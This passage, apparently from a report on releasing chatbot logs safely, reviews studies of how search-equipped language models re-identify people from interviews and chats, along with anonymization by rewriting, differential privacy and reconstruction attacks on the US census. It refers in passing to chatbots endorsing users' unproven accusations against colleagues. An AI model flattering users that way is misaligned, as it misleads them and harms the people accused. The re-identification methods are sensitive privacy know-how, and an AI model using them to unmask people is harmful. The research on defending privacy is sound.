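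Wen and Li ran fifteen set-ups, some of which used the same model with and without web search. The best five named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Of the answers that the six strongest set-ups marked as high confidence, 89 to 97 percent were correct. An intruder with thousands of transcripts could therefore ignore the doubtful answers and act on the rest without checking them.

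Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of the interviews, chosen from those whose subject at least one model had already identified. The success rate of 75.1 percent before any protection is therefore higher than it would be for a random selection. For each defence, the table gives the average success rate over twelve set-ups and the rate for the set-up that did best against it.

| Defence | Characters changed | Average success | Best set-up |
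|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Names masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Names masked, text then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Identifying passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Identifying passages cut | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Model instructed to protect privacy | none | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are. They include weak set-ups, such as a small model without web search that succeeded only 11.2 percent of the time on the unprotected text, and an intruder would use a stronger one. After masking, the strongest model, Kimi K3, still succeeded on 85.3 percent of the transcripts, and combining the results of all the models did not raise that figure. Masking fails because the software looks for names, while the identifying information is mostly in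 ordinary phrases that rarely contain any, such as a job described together with a project and the years it took.

The instruction in the last row does not help a lab that publishes a file, because the lab cannot control which model a reader uses or what instructions the reader gives it.

Inserting false details cut the models' average success rate by more than half, and it prevented every model from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 transcripts. This method is closer to the noise that statistical offices add to their data than to redaction. Wen and Li could apply it thoroughly because they had a list of true facts about each person, which a lab would not have for its users. Even so, some models treated an inconsistent detail as a transcription error and named the right person.

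Adding false details is also the most dangerous edit for research. Researchers can see a gap in a text and allow for it, but they cannot spot a convincing false detail. If a lab changed the pharmacist's job to hospital porter, a researcher might conclude that she should not have been counting drugs and that the chatbot should have told her so.

Cutting identifying passages worked about as well, without misleading anyone. To find the passages, Wen and Li had a model study the record of each attack, including the attackers' searches and the pages they returned, and mark the words that had led to the person. They then trained a small open model to recognise such passages in interviews it had not seen. The first model had also marked 77 percent of the text that the small model selected, up from 20 percent before training. The small model still missed nearly half of the text that the first model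 had marked. A lab could use the same approach on its own logs by attacking a sample of them and training a model on the passages that identified people, without having to list the quasi-identifiers in advance.

### Rewriting by language models

Instead of leaving gaps, a language model can rewrite the risky parts of a text. Staab and colleagues proposed the method that most later work builds on:

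1. One model reads the text and guesses eight facts about the author: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. It also explains which words led to each guess.
2. A second model edits those words.
3. The first model tries again on the edited text, and the two continue until it can no longer guess or until they reach a set number of rounds.

When GPT-4 guessed facts about 426 Reddit users from their original comments, it was right 86.7 percent of the time. Commercial masking software reduced this to 66.3 percent, and five rounds of rewriting reduced it to 41.6 percent. Rewriting had much the same effect as coarsening locations from city to country. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city in only 1.3 percent of cases, but the right country in 46.1 percent.

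Fifty volunteers also compared the results on a set of artificial comments, scoring them from 0 to 1. Masked text scored 0.38 for readability and 0.47 for keeping its original meaning, while rewritten text scored 0.89 and 0.73. Each further round of rewriting increased privacy but lost some meaning, and the score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

A rewritten text that hides all eight facts may still identify the person. It might give no clue to a scientist's age or income but describe an experiment that only one laboratory has done. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested re-identification directly, using 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which a search agent had already traced the speaker to one person or to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They edited the interviews with several methods and had three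 models with web search try to identify the speakers again.

They also measured how much useful information each method lost. They paired facts about each speaker's background with things the speaker had said about using AI. For the pharmacist, one pair would be "works nights" and "suspects a colleague". They then used a language model to judge how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover from the edited text.

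| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| Single rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| Single rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting, as in Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the new method | 2 to 7 | 76.1% |

The detailed instructions specified what to preserve as well as what to change. The model seems to have followed the first part better than the second, because its output protected people little better than masking did.

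AURA first has a model search the web for facts that might identify the particular speaker, and adds them to the eight standard facts. It then runs the repeated rewriting, but only to identify which words need to change. It goes back to the original, writes several possible replacements for only those words, and picks the version that reveals least, breaking ties in favor of the one that keeps more of the content. The longer list of facts seems to account for most of the gain in privacy. When Li and colleagues limited AURA to the eight standard facts and ran it on the same model as the older method, the two protected people about equally well. AURA still recovered 6.4 percentage points more of the pairs, but with so few interviews the real difference could be anywhere from close to zero to 12.7 points.

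AURA mostly loses the connection between what people said and who they were. The editing preserved 97.5 percent of the things that speakers had said about AI, compared with 76.1 percent of the pairs linking a statement to who the speaker was. Researchers could therefore use such text to count how often chatbots endorse accusations, but not to study why this chatbot came to agree with the pharmacist.

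Seven of 53 is still 13 percent, and the method does not guarantee protection against a better model. A lab can test its edited text only against models that exist at release, but people will keep copies for years. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing each release against several models and telling participants about the remaining risk.

### People without a public profile

The people in these studies were unusually easy to find. Scientists publish under their own names, and Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves on the open web. Many were well known, and three models named between 15 and 28 percent of them from memory, without a web search. Even within this group, the models confidently named about half of the professors on average, but only 6 percent of the actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

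A test on ordinary-looking accounts has a similar bias. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each person's posts and remove names, user names and web addresses, but keep details such as employers and interests. A search agent then named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. The cost was one to four dollars a person. But people who link an account to a professional profile are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that the method may succeed less often with people who are.

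Another of their experiments suggests that people who reveal more are at greater risk. They took Reddit users who had posted both in the largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to match each person's posts in the first to their posts in the rest. They matched 3.1 percent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, again with 90 percent of the matches correct. They matched 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The pharmacist is like the users in this second group because she has weeks of conversation, even if each message reveals little.

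Ko and colleagues took 1,916 real ChatGPT sessions from at most 12 people in their own group and used a model to select 30 conversations that touched on private matters. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the conversations to a search agent. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining a rough location, a research topic and events that matched a public career history. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group of candidates. The team also tested 40 search histories from the 2006 AOL release, chosen because they kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and confirmed 10 identities from public evidence. They say that such cases cannot show how often re-identification happens in practice, because public records that could confirm a match are scarce. They had also selected both sets because they looked promising for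 re-identification.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, come closest to a re-identification rate for ordinary users, although they linked conversations to other conversations and not to names. They sorted about 172,000 WildChat conversations by date and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous. For each of these, software searched the earlier conversations for the closest match in content. It linked at least one new conversation to the right person for up to about 10 percent of the users who had earlier conversations on file. The rate was 50 to 75 percent for people using AI to write code, whose conversations tend to return to the same projects, but the test included only about 30 such users. Rewriting the text with either of two tools made almost no difference, probably because a user can be linked through a single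 conversation.

The WildChat figure is easy to misread because the software also falsely matched 10 percent of the users who had no earlier conversations. If a release covered 10,000 people and an intruder already held chats from 1,000 of them, then at those rates the intruder would correctly link about 100 people and wrongly link about 900. The method is therefore poor at finding a particular person. However, it may still let an intruder group some conversations by user when a lab publishes them singly, without a code showing which came from the same user. This weakens any promise by the lab that such conversations can't be linked.

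None of these attackers knew the people they were looking for. The pharmacist has more to fear from her manager, who already knows her job, her shift and that she has twins, and so does not need to search for anything.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the manager's position. They picked three random facts from each of a set of WildChat conversations and medical notes, and reworded them to imitate what an acquaintance might know. A search program then used the three facts to look for the right record in the edited collection. It found the right conversation 97 percent of the time when the conversations were unedited, 82 percent after commercial masking, and 65 percent after three rounds of the rewriting designed by Staab and colleagues.

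An intruder who finds a record can read the rest of it. Xin and colleagues estimated that 74 percent of the original information remained after masking and 54 percent after rewriting. Their measure gives only 85 percent for unedited text, so masking had removed little.

How much rewriting reduced the text's usefulness for research depended on the task. The mix of topics in the WildChat conversations was as accurate after rewriting as before. Details mattered more for the medical notes, which came with exam questions about the patients. A model answered 69 percent of the questions correctly with the original notes, 62 percent with the rewritten ones and 44 percent with no notes, so rewriting removed more than a quarter of the improvement the notes provided.

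This test is harsher than real life because the three facts always came from the record, whereas an acquaintance may know many things that the person never typed. But it is also too mild, because a manager usually knows far more than three facts about an employee. To keep the pharmacist's manager from recognising her, a lab would have to coarsen her job, shift and family wherever they appear, including in the chatbot's replies. It would also have to disguise the colleague and the swapped nights, which are most of the evidence a researcher would use to judge whether the chatbot was right to agree with her.

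## Differential privacy and the 2020 US census

A lab can test its edited logs only against today's attackers. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy, whose protection does not depend on who the attackers are or what they know. The data holder must add enough random noise to whatever it publishes that the results would be roughly the same with or without any one person's data.

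### A noisy count

Suppose a lab publishes that last month its chatbot endorsed an unproven accusation against a colleague in conversations with 40 users. If an intruder can identify 39 of them and suspects that the pharmacist is the fortieth, the count confirms it. If the lab adds a random number and publishes 41 or 38 instead, the intruder can't tell whether the count includes her.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. What an exact figure reveals about someone depends on what each intruder already knows, and experts rarely agree about that. With a noisy figure, the data holder can instead ask how much likelier a given result becomes when the person's data go in. Differential privacy limits the answer:

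Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

*D* is the dataset, and *D*′ is the same dataset with one person's data removed or replaced. *M* is the program that computes the result and adds the noise. *S* is any set of results that the program might publish, and Pr stands for probability. The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in either order.

The privacy-loss budget, *ε*, sets the strength of the protection. At *ε* = 0, the results cannot depend on the data. At *ε* = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most 11 percent more likely, and at *ε* = 1, at most 2.7 times as likely. An intruder might know everything about the other users and think there is an even chance that the pharmacist is among the 40. After seeing the published figure, the intruder could be at most 52 percent sure of this with *ε* = 0.1, or 73 percent sure with *ε* = 1.

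The simplest way to satisfy the definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number *x* with probability density

*p*(*x*) = (*ε*/2*Δ*) × e^(−*ε*|*x*|/*Δ*)

The sensitivity, *Δ*, is the most that one person can change the count. If each user counts at most once, *Δ* is 1. The probability density of publishing 42 is then proportional to e^(−2*ε*) if the true count is 40, and to e^(−3*ε*) if the pharmacist is missing and the true count is 39. The first density is e^*ε* times the second, which is the largest ratio the definition allows.

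The average size of the noise, ignoring its sign, is *Δ*/*ε*. If the lab counts conversations instead of users, and lets each user contribute up to five, *Δ* is 5 and the noise is five times as large.

| | Average noise, *ε* = 1 | Average noise, *ε* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each user counts once | 1 (95% of the time within 3) | 10 (within 30) |
| Each user counts up to five times | 5 (within 15) | 50 (within 150) |

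Researchers would hardly notice the noise in the top left cell. If the lab drew its conversations at random, another sample of the same size would typically give a count about six higher or lower. But at *ε* = 0.1, the noise would usually exceed this sampling error. Noise would also be a problem if researchers broke the 40 users down by state and age, because most of the resulting counts would be 0 or 1, and even noise of size 1 would be at least as large as the counts.

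### Adding up the losses

Noise protects people less each time a data holder publishes something new about them. Suppose the lab publishes the same count 100 times, with fresh noise at *ε* = 1 each time. Anyone can average the 100 figures, and the average will almost always round to the true count of 40. Under differential privacy, the budgets of separate releases add up, a property called composition, so the lab has used a total of 100. A lab that plans a monthly report must decide in advance how much to use in total and divide it among the months.

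If each person appears in only one of several groups, the lab can use the whole privacy budget for each group. Calculations on an already public result use none of the budget.

Older methods have no such accounting. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022), which describes the Census Bureau's system, argues against suppression partly because it fails abruptly when an intruder knows more than the office assumed. In the table of missing stock, for example, anyone who learned one of the four hidden numbers could work out the other three. Differential privacy weakens gradually, at a rate the data holder can calculate. The data holder can also publish its program and settings, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret, so researchers can allow for the noise in their analysis.

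### What the guarantee covers

The formula limits the effect of "one person's data", but a data holder has to decide what that means (the "privacy unit"). Kifer and colleagues assume that each person has exactly one record. This nearly holds for a census, but a chatbot user may have hundreds of conversations. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing the privacy unit as a particular difficulty with text.

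Suppose the pharmacist had fifteen conversations about the missing stock, and the lab protects each conversation with *ε* = 1. For all fifteen together the limit is *ε* = 15, so her conversations could make a result up to about three million times likelier. To protect her, the lab must make the user the privacy unit and cap how much each user can contribute, though someone with two accounts would still count as two users.

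The guarantee also does not cover general truths, such as the link between smoking and cancer, because people could learn them without any one person's data. A lab could still publish a finding that chatbots often endorse accusations, even though the pharmacist's manager might then trust her less.

### The TopDown algorithm

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its staff concluded that earlier tables had exposed people's answers. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* set out a plan to use differential privacy again for block populations, but the Bureau is now looking for alternatives because the Department of Commerce has prohibited noise infusion.

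The first major product, in August 2021, was the data that states use to draw voting districts. It divides people by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence, which makes 2,016 combinations. For each of 5.9 million census blocks, the smallest areas on the Bureau's maps, the system had to estimate how many people fit each combination. That is nearly 12 billion counts for about 331 million people, so almost all the true counts are zero.

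The Bureau's TopDown algorithm works as follows:

1. Officials divide the budget among six geographic levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. Every resident counts at all six levels, so the losses add up.
2. At each level, the algorithm counts people by the four characteristics, separately and in combination. It adds noise to each count, drawn from a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Some noisy counts come out negative.
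3. Starting with the nation, it searches for the set of counts that is closest to the noisy ones but contains no negative numbers, and rounds these to whole numbers.
4. It fixes the national counts and repeats the third step for the states, which must add up to them. It then fixes the states and moves on to the counties, and so on down to the blocks.
5. It writes one artificial record for each person in the final counts, and the Bureau's ordinary software turns these records into tables.

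Adding noise only to block counts would be simpler, but the errors would add up in larger areas. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, noise of variance 1 in every block would produce a typical error of about 2,400 people in the national total. Dividing the same privacy budget equally among the six levels gives a typical error of about 2.4 people at each level. This makes block counts less accurate but counts for much larger areas far more accurate.

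The Bureau did not divide the budget equally:

| Level | Share of the budget for data on people |
|---|---|
| Nation | 3% |
| States | 35% |
| Counties | 11% |
| Tracts | 17% |
| Block groups | 31% |
| Blocks | 4% |

Most of the states' share went to separating the population of American Indian and Alaska Native areas from the rest of each state. The states' total populations needed none of it, because the Bureau published them exactly. The Constitution bases each state's seats in the House of Representatives on an actual count, and officials decided that exact totals were the clearest way to comply. The algorithm also kept the exact number of housing units in each block and the exact number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student dormitories. The Bureau already shares such counts with local governments to keep its address list up to date. The algorithm did add noise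 to the number of people living in these buildings.

### How removing negative counts creates bias

The noise is equally likely to raise or lower a count, so noisy counts are right on average. The adjustment in the third and fourth steps biases them. Suppose a block group has a fixed total of 100 people, all living in a single one of its five blocks.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Total |
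|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| After noise | 4 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 100 | 100 |
| Negatives set to zero | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 106 |
| Closest counts that add up to 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Setting the negative counts to zero adds six people. To restore the total, the algorithm subtracts two from each of the three blocks whose counts are still above zero. Block 1's final count is two too high, and Block 5's is two too low. Different noise would give different numbers, but an empty block's count can only stay at zero or rise, and because the total is fixed, any rise must be offset by lower counts in the populated blocks.

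When the Bureau ran the final system on 2010 census data, empty blocks gained 2.7 people on average. Among blocks with at least 1,000 residents, the median error was a loss of 26 people. The Bureau reduced this bias at higher geographic levels by settling each area's total population first and then fitting the details to it. It could not remove the bias entirely because its software required whole records and could not tabulate negative counts.

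An AI lab that publishes only counts of failures could avoid this problem by leaving in the negative and fractional values and explaining them. Researchers who averaged the counts over many months would then get the right answer.

### What the Bureau's budget guarantees

The Bureau set accuracy targets and then looked for the smallest budget that would meet them. For example, in places with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of the census count at least 95 percent of the time. The Bureau then raised the budget after other users of the data asked for accuracy in other figures.

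The Bureau measured its budget on a different scale, *ρ*, which suits bell-shaped noise and also adds up over releases. To convert it, Kifer and colleagues give a formula that works out as

*ε* = *ρ* + 2√(*ρ* ln(1/*δ*))

Here *δ* is an upper limit on the chance that the privacy loss exceeds *ε*, and the Bureau used one in ten billion.

| Version of the redistricting data | *ρ* | *ε* |
|---|---|---|
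| Test version, April 2021, smaller budget | 0.1885 | 4.4 |
| Test version, April 2021, larger budget | 1.095 | 11.1 |
| Published data | 2.63 | 18.2 |

The Bureau allocated 2.56 of the final *ρ* to data on people and 0.07 to data on housing. In June 2021 it announced an *ε* of 19.61, the sum of separate values for people and housing. Later products, with more detail on ages and households, had their own additional budgets.

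An *ε* of 18.2 gives a very weak formal guarantee. It allows one person's data to make a result up to about 80 million times more likely. An intruder who initially thought a fact about someone had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could end up 99 percent sure of it.

But this limit describes the worst case, which would very rarely occur. Kifer and colleagues also describe the guarantee as a test. An intruder who knows everyone else's record tries to detect that a particular person gave one answer rather than another, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Blind guessing would detect it 5 percent of the time. By their formula for bell-shaped noise, the best possible use of the published data would raise this to about 74 percent.

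The protection is much stronger for some facts than for others, which a single *ε* for the whole census doesn't show. If the intruder knows someone's block group and wants to know their block, only the block-level noise matters, and blocks received 4 percent of the budget. The same formula then gives a detection rate of about 12 percent.

These figures also exclude the exact totals, which have no protection. In *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) find that once these totals are included, the definition compares only datasets that agree on every one of them, so it does not protect anything the totals reveal. They also find that the privacy unit is a record in the edited census file, not a person who answered. The Bureau estimates missing answers, so one household's answers may affect other records that the guarantee treats as separate.

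Bailie and colleagues applied the same analysis to a form of record swapping, the method used in earlier censuses. Swapping had a smaller *ε*, but only because it keeps many more totals exact. They liken judging systems by *ε* alone to comparing sums of money in different currencies without an exchange rate. If an AI lab announced that it had released data with *ε* = 2, outsiders would need to know the privacy unit, which figures, if any, were released exactly, and the privacy budgets of the lab's other releases to interpret that number.

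### Noise in words

Everything so far concerns numbers that a data holder computes from many people's data. Publishing the conversations themselves is much harder. If the lab adds noise to each message separately, the definition treats any two messages as neighbours, as Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) explain in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*. With a small *ε*, any text the lab publishes in place of the pharmacist's message about the missing boxes would have to be almost as likely to appear if she had asked for a soup recipe instead. Such text would be useless to researchers.

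Computer scientists have therefore weakened the requirement. Under metric differential privacy, the limit becomes e^(*ε* × *d*), where *d* is the distance in meaning between two texts. This makes it hard to tell whether the original word was "night" or "evening", but easier to tell that it was not "soup". A typical program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. It adds noise to the numbers and substitutes the word whose numbers are now closest. Because the program replaces each word separately, it might turn "Seal looked odd too" into "Walrus seemed strange also".

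The guarantee applies to one word at a time, and the budgets of all the words add up. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) tested four such methods on reviews, emails and posts from a mental health forum, using settings from the original papers. The budget for a text of average length ranged from 7 to 6,098. These values are not directly comparable with the census figures, because the distance also affects the limit, but a long conversation would need a larger budget still. The output also has as many words as the original, so an intruder can rule out every text of a different length, and the guarantee holds only among texts of the same length.

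Mattern and colleagues measured how well the noise hides an author. They replaced the words in 10,000 film reviews by ten people, then trained two programs on the altered text, one to recognise the author and one to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A serious attacker would also train on altered text. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Text | Recognising the author | Recognising the opinion |
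|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Word noise, *ε* = 10 per word | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Word noise, *ε* = 8 per word | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Word noise, *ε* = 6 per word | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.62 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.43 |

At *ε* = 10 the author is still easy to recognise. At *ε* = 6 the author is harder to recognise, but the program can barely detect whether the reviewer liked the film, a much simpler task than judging whether a chatbot was right to believe a pharmacist. The noise would have looked far more effective against a weaker attacker. A program trained only on the original reviews scored 0.28 at *ε* = 10 because its training included no altered text.

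Paraphrasing with a language model balanced privacy and usefulness better. The model picks each word partly at random, which provides a formal privacy guarantee, and it can reorder sentences to disguise the author's style. But the privacy budget also grows with the length of the text, and the paraphrase still loses much of the reviewer's opinion.

Meisenbacher and colleagues found similar weaknesses in SanText, a method that replaces mainly the rarer words. On restaurant and business reviews by ten people, a program trained on altered text identified the writer 83 to 86 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a program working with the originals. They then gave a language model three pairs of altered and original reviews and asked it to restore the rest. The restored reviews were closer in meaning to the originals than the altered ones were, but the writer was identified less often,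 69 to 72 percent of the time, probably because the model wrote in its own style.

This would be a bad trade for the pharmacist, because her manager would recognise her mainly from facts, which a language model can restore. Both experiments also tested style with only ten authors, so they cannot show how often an intruder would identify one person among millions of users.

### One fact in many conversations

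Making the user the privacy unit avoids adding up budgets word by word, but it can leave information exposed when several people write about the same thing. Suppose eight employees of the pharmacy each tell the chatbot that the same colleague is tampering with the stock. If the lab removes any one of them from the data, seven accounts remain. A release could therefore describe the colleague in some detail while satisfying a strict guarantee for each user. For the eight employees as a group, the guarantee weakens to 8*ε*, and the colleague has no guarantee of his own because he never used the chatbot. To protect him, the lab would first have to find every conversation that mentions him, under whatever name or description.

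The pharmacist has the opposite problem if she is the only one who wrote about the thefts. The release must be almost the same without her, so it cannot include her story in any recognisable form. If thousands of users had similar experiences, a lab could publish what their conversations have in common, as counts or as artificial conversations. Researchers could then learn that chatbots tend to give in after weeks of small additions to a story, but they could not read how it happened to her.

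## Whether exact census tables expose individuals

The Census Bureau's argument for adding noise to the 2020 census has five steps:

1. Enough exact tables about the same people determine the individual records behind them.
2. An outsider can match those records to a file of names and addresses.
3. The matches reveal facts that the outsider did not already know.
4. Record swapping, which protected the 2010 tables, does not prevent this.
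5. The Bureau therefore needs noise with a provable limit on what the tables reveal.

Critics have disputed every step, most sharply the Bureau's claim that the matches reveal something new. An outsider can guess many census answers correctly without rebuilding any records.

### A block of seven people

Reconstruction means working back from published tables to the individual records. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that reconstruction is hard to prevent. Suppose a lab holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of *n* users, and tells anyone who asks how many users in a given group have a yes, with an error of at most *E*. An outsider asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within *E*. Such a list can be wrong about at most 4*E* users. Consider the group of users whom the list wrongly marks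 as yes. Their true count is zero, so the lab's answer for that group is at most *E*, and the list can fit this answer only if the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2*E* users as no.

This version needs an answer for every possible group. Dinur and Nissim also proved that far fewer groups, chosen at random, are enough to recover nearly all the facts if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, which is 100 for 10,000 users.

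*Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) gives a small example with an invented block. The statistical office withholds every figure about fewer than three people and publishes the rest.

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
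| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

A patient reader can solve it by hand:

1. The males' ages add up to 3 × 44 = 132. The middle one is 30, so the other two add up to 102, and the oldest must be at least 72.
2. The white residents' ages add up to 72. The middle one is 24, so the other two add up to 48, and nobody in this group can be 72. The oldest male is therefore Black. Only one male is Black, so the 30-year-old is white, and the white residents are 18, 24 and 30.
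3. The Black residents' ages add up to 194, and those of the Black females to 110, so the oldest male is 84. The youngest male is then 102 − 84 = 18, which makes the 24-year-old female.
4. The middle Black female is 36, and the other two have ages that add up to 74. The median for all four Black residents, 51, lies halfway between 36 and the next age up, which must be 66. The youngest is 8.
5. The married residents' ages add up to 216 out of 266, leaving 50 for the three single residents. Only the three youngest fit.

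Free software can solve the same table in under a tenth of a second on a 2013 laptop. Withholding more figures gives limited protection. Without the row for Black females, only two sets of residents fit the table. Without the rows for females and males, eight sets fit, but all eight contain the same four Black residents, with the same ages, sexes and marital status.

### The 2010 reconstruction

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023; final version 2025) tried this on the whole country. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. The team took 34 sets of tables, containing about 5 billion separate statistics for inhabited areas, and used software to search for records that would reproduce them all. Each record consisted of a person's block, sex, age, race and Hispanic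 origin.

Two of the tables showed how many males and females each block had in each of 38 age bands, so the software mostly had to work out each person's race and Hispanic origin. To measure how much the tables left undetermined, the team calculated the largest share of a block's records that could differ between any two solutions. The share was zero in 70 percent of inhabited blocks, which had 97 million residents. Across the country, at most 20.1 percent of records could differ. Anyone can repeat this calculation, because it uses only public tables.

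One block with a single solution, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Twelve were Black and four were white, and only one was a man aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knows that a 68-year-old man lived there can look up his race.

The 97 million records are exact in the sense that they match the Bureau's file as it stood after swapping, with ages given in bands. When all the rebuilt records were compared with people's original answers, 91.9 percent were correct with ages in bands, but only 46.6 percent with ages in single years.

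The team then linked the rebuilt records to named people by block, sex and age, using two files of names. One came from four commercial data companies. The other used names, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself to simulate an attacker with perfect information. The Bureau calls each link a putative re-identification and counts it as confirmed if the race and Hispanic origin in the rebuilt record match that person's real answers.

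| File of names | Putative | Confirmed | Links confirmed | Confirmed by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 166 million (58%) | 68 million (24%) | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Perfect | 268 million (97%) | 209 million (76%) | 77.9% | 76.6% |

The commercial file did badly mainly because it was out of date or wrong. Only 37 percent of its records matched the census on where a person lived, their sex and their age band. Even if the Bureau had published everyone's original answers, the share of confirmed links would have risen only to 49.4 percent.

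### What guessing achieves

The figures for guessing are for an attacker who ignores the rebuilt records and guesses that everyone has the most common race and Hispanic origin in their block. This attacker does better than one who uses the rebuilt records when both have the commercial file, and almost as well when both have the perfect file. The national totals therefore don't show that the tables exposed anyone.

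Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) made this objection in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. They were responding to an early version of the results, in which 46.5 percent of rebuilt records matched somebody in the block on exact age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes were drawn at random from national figures. They then drew 10,000 more people, checked each one against every block, and found someone of the same age and sex 52.6 percent of the time. Guessing the most common race and Hispanic origin is right for 77.8 percent of people, so chance alone should produce a match on all four traits about 40.9 percent of the time (0.526 × 0.778).

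Abowd and colleagues reply that this simulation counts too many matches. If a block has one 40-year-old woman and the simulation draws ten 40-year-old women, it counts ten matches, but the Bureau's method lets each resident match only once. They are right about the simulation, but their own figures for guessing use the Bureau's method and still support the objection.

In blocks with fewer than ten people, however, the early reconstruction did much better than random draws. It matched all four traits just over 20 percent of the time, while random draws matched age and sex only 2.6 percent of the time. Ruggles argues in *Response to Hullman's Blog Post* that data with an error rate of nearly 80 percent are of little use to an intruder, but still suggests that the Bureau merge tiny blocks into larger ones.

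The final version of the Bureau's study explains most of those errors. With ages grouped into bands, 74 percent of the rebuilt records in these blocks matched the original answers, the same share as in the swapped file. So the reconstruction recovered the swapped file almost perfectly, and the remaining errors came from swapping.

### People who differ from their neighbours

Abowd and colleagues answer the guessing objection by asking what an outsider could infer about someone if the census had left that person out. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents are white, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is white, whether or not she filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues treat such guesses as general truths, and so does Francis, who argues against the Bureau in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*. Francis argues that the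 Bureau publishes block data so that people can learn things like the majority race, and that using the data this way is not an attack.

If a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident, tables made without the Asian resident's record would describe nine white people, and anyone guessing from them would get the tenth person's race wrong. An outsider who guesses it correctly from the full tables must have learned it from that person's own answer.

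The team therefore looked at 3.4 million people in blocks with a single solution. Each was the only person of their sex and age band in their block, and their race or Hispanic origin differed from the most common one there. The table shows how often an attacker with the perfect file would be right.

| How the attacker infers race and Hispanic origin | Everyone | The 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
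| Commonest answer in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's population | 66.3% | 20.2% |

This is good evidence that the tables exposed some people. The paper's summary slightly overstates the evidence, because the 95.2 percent covers only people for whom the attacker found a link. The attack linked 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people and was right about 2.3 million, which is 68 percent of the group and less than 1 percent of the country's population. A broader group included 23.8 million people who lived in blocks with fewer than 100 residents and whose race or origin differed from the most common one in their block. More than half of the links in that group were correct.

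A real attacker would also face difficulties that these rates leave out. The team used the confidential answers to decide who differed from their neighbours. An outsider can see only who appears to differ in the rebuilt file, and some of those records are there because the Bureau swapped a household into the block. With the commercial file, the rate was again about 95 percent, but only among people whose address in that file was correct, and a buyer couldn't have known which ones were correct.

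The attack also revealed only race and Hispanic origin, which neighbours can often see. Ruggles and Van Riper say census answers are not very sensitive and are often available from public records. Abowd and colleagues say that race was only an example, and that a similar attack using more tables might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. They did not try to reconstruct households, so it is unknown how well such an attack would work.

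### Many solutions

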